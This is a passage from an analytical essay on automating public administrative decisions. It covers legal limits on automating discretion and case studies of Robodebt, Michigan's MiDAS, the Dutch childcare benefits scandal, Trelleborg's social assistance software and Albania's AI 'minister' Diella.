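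The Canadian result depends on how the managers answer the questionnaire. If they stress that the office can reverse a refusal in a day, the system may be rated level II, and the directive would let it make every decision. If they consider that a refused claimant may lose her flat in the meantime, it is more likely to be rated level III. They could also split the system, so that a program only grants claims and officials decide the refusals. The program could hardly cause anyone to lose a home, so it might run unattended.

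None of these laws would let a claimant choose in advance whether a person or a machine decides her case. She would have the most influence in Germany, where the office may have to take her case out of automated processing because of facts she reports.

### Whether a machine may exercise discretion

Several legal systems do not allow discretionary decisions to be automated. In 2021 the Spanish region of Aragon, like Germany, banned automatic decisions that require subjective criteria. The usual argument is that legislatures grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and a program can handle only the cases its makers foresaw.

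Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, think it is nearly impossible to draw a line between mechanical decisions and those that require judgment. Someone has to interpret the law before a computer can apply it, so even a decision that looks mechanical has judgments built into its software. A housing law might base an allowance on the income of the "household" and leave no discretion about the amount. The program must still count a lodger who shares the family's meals as either part of the household or not. Galetta and Hofmann mention that software already handles most applications for housing benefits in Norway, so such questions are not rare.

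German law shows that a legal limit on automation can also be set in the wrong place. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of the phrase "prevailing public interest", which in law has one correct reading that a court can check. A decision that depends on this phrase involves no discretion, so section 35a would not rule out automating it, though no ordinary program could apply the phrase. In other cases, an official formally has discretion but only one choice is lawful. A machine could make that choice without any loss, and some scholars think the law already allows it.

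These examples show that whether a decision is discretionary is a poor guide to how difficult it is, but the distinction still has a use. When a statute says that the office "may" waive the savings limit, the legislature wanted somebody to consider the individual case. That is a reason to keep a person making that decision, even if other decisions need one just as much.

Covilla would allow authorities to use AI in discretionary decisions under certain conditions. He argues that officials often exercise discretion by looking for patterns and making predictions, for example when they decide in which districts to inspect fruit sellers, and that machine learning can do this part of the work. The authority would still have to consider the relevant facts of the case carefully and give reasons, and courts would have to be able to examine how the authority developed and used the system. The conditions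 should be stricter when a decision affects individuals more severely.

Covilla's examples are the easiest ones for his view. An inspector can check whether a prediction about where rotten fruit will turn up was right, and a wrong one wastes only an afternoon. A ruling on hardship can't be checked this way, and past decisions show only what officials used to think a family was owed. His conditions would let an official use software to find out how many similar families later fell behind on their rent, but they give much weaker support for letting software rule on the waiver.

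Automating a discretionary decision moves the choice to an earlier point, which Ferrari Zumbini calls the "anticipation" of discretion. A hospital authority that wants software to rank patients must decide how much age and severity count before any patient arrives. In another of her examples, a town asks a company to redesign its bus routes. If the company returns a single plan, its programmers may have settled how to trade shorter journeys against lower costs or wider coverage, perhaps without realising that they were making a political choice. She suggests that the town ask for several plans that weight these goals differently and choose among them itself.

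In the benefits office, the council might define hardship as spending more than 40% of income on rent. A family at 39% with a seriously ill child would then get no waiver. Officials often work with guidelines like this already, but an official can depart from the guideline when she reads about the child.

English law forbids a public body to "fetter its discretion", which means binding itself to a fixed rule when the law expects it to consider individual cases. Ferrari Zumbini explains that a court could apply this doctrine to an algorithm that turns a case-by-case judgment into a formula. British data protection law might therefore allow the office to automate the hardship waiver while administrative law forbids it.

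A system that uses a language model could read the family's letter and make an exception, so the objection about rigidity is weaker for such a system. But Galetta and Hofmann warn that more adaptive systems may be less consistent. The council would find it harder to predict which families will get a waiver, and to explain why it granted one to one family but not to its neighbour.

Limiting the machine to advice may not preserve officials' discretion either. Galetta and Hofmann compare some human decisions to a *trompe-l'oeil*, a painting that creates an illusion of depth, because the official who gives final approval may be unable to investigate the case afresh.

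Galetta and Hofmann would rather regulate the system and each decision separately. A legal basis should set out in some detail what the system may do, and each decision should come with full reasons, including the information it relied on. The town would then have to adopt the 40% figure openly before any software used it. A refused family could argue that the figure is unlawful, or accept it and argue that the office should have made an exception for their child.

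## What happened when public offices delegated decisions

When an office automates a decision, much of its officials' discretion passes to whoever turns the law into software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced this shift in two Dutch public services. It started from political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 argument that "street-level" officials, such as welfare workers and police officers, effectively make policy because they decide how general rules apply to the people in front of them.

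### From the counter to the software

Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had a lot of decision-making power. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. At times the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

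Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first stored records and printed decisions. But a computer could take over a step only if officials had standardized the earlier steps, so each piece of automation led to more. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, which Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. Later, students began to enter their own details and the computer decided. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, staff design and maintain the software, and an official looks at a case only if the student objects.

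Traffic fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the speed and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine, even if a sign was missing. At first the agency didn't print its telephone number on the notices.

The designers of the student system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A student could argue with an official who thought she needed less money than a boy, but she would probably never meet the designer who had defined her travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis found that politicians had approved the new laws and the spending on computers without explicitly debating whether they wanted this shift from officials to designers.

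One advantage of the change is that a computer isn't influenced by things an official might notice, such as who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which decisions complied better with the law when software supported the whole decision. Most errors arose when the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. They therefore suggest that the screen-level arrangement, which keeps an official in charge, may be the worst of the three.

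To control the software's designers, Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament check how agencies translate laws into software, and that agencies publish the resulting decision rules. They also want citizens to be able to point out circumstances that the software doesn't cover. They limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and they expect the shift to software to be easiest where the law takes the form "if this, then that".

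They also thought software had brought the execution of the law almost perfectly into line with the legislation. That is true only if the designers program the rule in the law, and in Australia they programmed a different one.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from 2015 to 2019 under several official names, which Services Australia, now the benefits agency, lists on its website. A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

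Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits at the time, compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had given the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If a person didn't explain a difference, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights it covered and calculated what she should have received.

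Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the software assumes she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but the department could add a 10% penalty and bill her A$6,435.

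Officials had previously caught many such mistakes. The department used to examine about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt instead. The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week.

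The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters and told officers to direct people online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

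The department also had good reason to expect that many people wouldn't reply, because only about 40% had made contact in trials in 2015. It sent letters to addresses that were years out of date and asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

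Cabinet ministers set this level of delegation, but they relied on a false description of what they were delegating. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the department's officials devised the scheme, that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, authorised further work on it in February 2015, and that a Cabinet committee approved it in March. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The document Morrison signed noted that the law would need to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no legislation was required.

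Floridi and colleagues say people must know how a machine would act before they delegate to it, but the committee's papers hid the most important fact about this one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ministers had formal authority, but the officials who drafted the proposal had much of the real authority. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during the drafting and another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

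The errors became public within months. In December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian media carried many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The department paused the online system, but restarted it after the Ombudsman reported in April that it followed the law. Ministers then cited the report against their critics.

Appeals against individual decisions, which many people regard as the main safeguard against bad automation, corrected some debts but did not stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled several debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem had little chance of learning about them.

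Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on them. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In 2015 it had expected the whole package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion.

Compensation took longer. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. Fixed payments were due to begin in October 2026. Claimants who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more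 than eleven years after the first wave of online debts.

The Commission called Robodebt "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its set actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The system did not use machine learning. Removing people was only part of the problem. A manual version in 2015 also raised debts from employers' figures when people didn't reply, and an official who applies an unlawful formula by hand gets the same wrong answer as a computer would. The older checks worked because officers looked for people's actual fortnightly earnings.

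The Commission recommended that a public body audit automated decisions and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Bovens and Zouridis had suggested much the same 21 years earlier. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer checked. If she didn't answer in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

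The agency's managers chose this level of delegation and hired private contractors to build the system. State law let the agency penalise fraud, but fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of that. A claimant could have to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned they had been accused when their tax refund did not arrive.

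The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, 85% (about 34,000) were wrong. Another 22,589 had involved some human work, and 44% of those (nearly 10,000) were wrong.

The error rate was lower when officials were involved, but their involvement may not be the reason. The agency did not assign cases at random, so officials may have handled the ones with clearer evidence. Even with officials involved, the 44% error rate was far too high for accusations of fraud. It may have stayed that high because the officials worked with the same discrepancies and questionnaires.

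Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that year. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state, and the state then agreed to a US$20 million settlement. Like Robodebt, MiDAS made its findings by fixed rules.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority delegated an earlier step, choosing which files officials should examine. From 2013 it used a risk model to score childcare benefit applications and sent those with high scores to its staff. This model did use machine learning, deriving its scores from past cases. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

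Officials made the formal decisions, but the model gave them only the score. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, nobody told them why the system had flagged a file. So they couldn't check whether the reason was good, and a warning without a reason may lead someone to keep looking until they find a fault.

The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for even a small fault, such as failing to pay a minor part of the childcare costs themselves. Many parents faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, which could ruin them. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019, so officials and judges thought they had almost no discretion over how much to reclaim, where it was needed most.

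The tax authority itself had decided to use the model and chosen its risk factors. Parents, a lawyer for some of them, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and that December a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had done parents an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and the tax authority stopped using the model.

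The algorithm was only part of the cause of the scandal, though people often blame it for the whole. Many of the families came under suspicion without the model, because investigators suspected certain childminding agencies of fraud and treated all their customers as probable cheats. Even a perfectly fair risk model would not have protected those families from the investigators' suspicion or from the all-or-nothing rule.

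In other cases, however, the model did determine whom officials looked at. Putri and Syahrina's review of empirical studies, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, found the same arrangement in SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The software selected the cases, so officials no longer decided whom to investigate. Even an official who clears every innocent person selected can't help those harmed by the investigation itself, or notice guilty people the software never selects.

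### Social assistance in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a town in southern Sweden, has had no comparable scandal from automating some decisions on social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who can't support themselves. Its software follows fixed rules to carry out the steps a clerk would, such as looking up an applicant's income in official records and comparing it with the limit. Staff quoted by Putri and Syahrina estimated that the software makes about a third of the decisions, and many others are partly automated.

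Caseworkers still handle the remaining applications and help people find work. The town's managers introduced the software to give them more time for this. The managers reported that many applicants received an answer within about a day instead of after more than a week.

Critics questioned whether the town had the authority to delegate decisions to a program. Sweden's local government act allowed councils to delegate decisions to committees and employees but did not provide for automatic decisions until it was amended in 2022. A trade union complained to the parliamentary ombudsman, and a journalist went to court to obtain the program's source code. When another town, Kungsbacka, tried to copy the model, most of the caseworkers concerned resigned.

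Putri and Syahrina describe these disputes as a new form of contestation, in which people challenge the system's logic instead of an individual decision. They also found that responsibility had spread to IT specialists, as Bovens and Zouridis predicted. In Swedish social assistance, they found that automation reduced contact between caseworkers and applicants.

Several features of the scheme probably made it safer than Robodebt. People apply regularly, so the figures are recent and applicants still have the documents. An applicant who is underpaid notices within weeks, while the Australians received demands about jobs they had left years before. The software also looks up income for the relevant period instead of estimating it from an annual total.

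The lack of a scandal is still only weak evidence that the decisions are right, because many wrongly refused applicants may never appeal. The town would need the same kind of random check on refusals as the benefits office.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents. It is based on a large language model, unlike Robodebt, MiDAS or the software in Trelleborg.

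The announcement did not make clear which decisions Diella would take. Buying a bridge, for example, involves writing the specification, choosing the criteria, scoring the bids and awarding the contract. The government spoke of handing over tenders step by step, but did not say which steps would come first or what human oversight there would be. By the end of 2025, the government had not identified any contract that Diella had awarded alone.

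Diella was not legally a minister. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, and the opposition argued that the constitution allows only humans to be ministers. Rama therefore chose the level of delegation and kept the formal power, so Diella's title was a poor guide to who would decide a tender.

Even delegating all the scoring to Diella might not stop corruption. An official who wanted to favour one builder could write a specification that only that builder could meet, and Diella would then select that builder by applying the rigged rules correctly. The power would lie with the people who wrote the specification and configured the system, so anti-corruption checks would have to cover them.

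### Discretion across 21 studies

Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies, published between 2020 and 2025, of how automation affected officials' discretion. They asked how extensive the automation was in each sector and whether it narrowed officials' judgment, supported it or left it largely unchanged.

| Sector | Studies | Usual role of the software | Officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
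| Welfare and public health | 13 | Recommends a decision | Narrowed |
| Employment services | 4 | Decides unless an official intervenes | Narrowed most |
| Permits, inspections and similar work | 2 | Recommends a decision | Supported, with some narrowing |
| Courts | 1 | Recommends a decision | Supported, with some narrowing |
| Policing | 1 | Supplies information | Much as before |

Researchers have argued that automation goes furthest where officials were already sorting people into standard categories, as employment offices do when they estimate who is likely to stay out of work. In the Swedish employment service, officials still formally make the decision but may seldom depart from the software's recommendation, and some described themselves as operators of the system. In Portugal, by contrast, employment advisers largely kept relying on their own judgment because the tool used data from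 2009 and 2010 and fitted poorly into their daily work.

Discretion did not always move to software designers. The law governing Estonia's unemployment insurance fund is so strict that the system has nothing to interpret when it decides a claim. Legislators made the choices when they wrote the law, and claimants can find out who voted for it. In Poland, by contrast, the system that profiled jobseekers applied criteria that were not in the legislation, such as how far a person was willing to commute.

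Officials who lost discretion sometimes regained some of it by manipulating the software. In a study of child welfare in the United States, 80% of the staff reported that an assessment algorithm contradicted their expertise. Some entered false scores so that foster families would receive more money. These workers may have meant well, but the records misdescribed the children, and nobody could review the workers' actual judgments because they went unrecorded.

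The review is more useful for its individual cases than for its ranking of sectors. It classes welfare as a sector in which software only recommends, but one of the 13 welfare studies is about Robodebt, whose online phase had no meaningful human involvement. The only policing study is about national security advice and is also listed under welfare, so there are 20 different studies. In the count by country, ten of the 21 studies come from Sweden or the Netherlands. Putri and Syahrina searched only one database, for open-access articles in English, and accept that this may have excluded relevant work.

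The review's categories also describe how much discretion officials have, not how well they use it. The review counts the courts as a sector where automation supports discretion, because the judge still decides. That fairly describes who holds the power, but software that suggests an outcome seems to have made the legal staff who prepare cases worse at their task. In the Dutch court study, they correctly anticipated the judge's decision 67% of the time without the software and 48% of the time with it.

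### What scandals can and cannot show

Scandals alone don't show how often automated decisions fail, because software that works, such as a system that renews vehicle registrations correctly every day, doesn't lead to a public inquiry. A system that attracts little attention may still be failing. Robodebt raised unlawful debts for four years, and for much of that time its defenders could cite a favourable report from the Ombudsman.

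Reports of scandals also rarely compare the system with the people it replaced. Nobody reported how often Michigan's officials had wrongly accused people before MiDAS, so we can tell from the 85% that the system was unacceptable, but not how much worse it was than the officials. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants never caused a scandal of this size, partly because they acted unfairly in thousands of separate decisions. A faulty program repeats one mistake, which does more damage at once but is easier to recognise as a single problem and to correct for everybody.

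The causes within each case are hard to separate. Robodebt combined automation with an unlawful formula, a reversed burden of proof, a search through years of old records and officials who hid legal advice. A lawful formula might have prevented most of the harm even with no official involved in the decisions. In the Netherlands, a more lenient repayment rule would have protected parents whether a machine or an investigator had selected them.

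Most of these failures also came from simple programs. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and of the systems here that caused a scandal, only the Dutch risk model learned from data. These cases are good evidence of what happens when an office applies a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people and makes it hard to object, but much weaker evidence about language models. A language model might notice that a woman's annual earnings all came from six months of work, but it might also make mistakes that are harder to trace because they vary from one claimant to the next.

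Michigan's review is the most informative of these sources because the agency re-examined its fraud findings, including those that nobody had appealed. But the review covered only people the agency had accused, so it could not show how many fraudulent claims MiDAS had missed or how many honest claimants it had not flagged.
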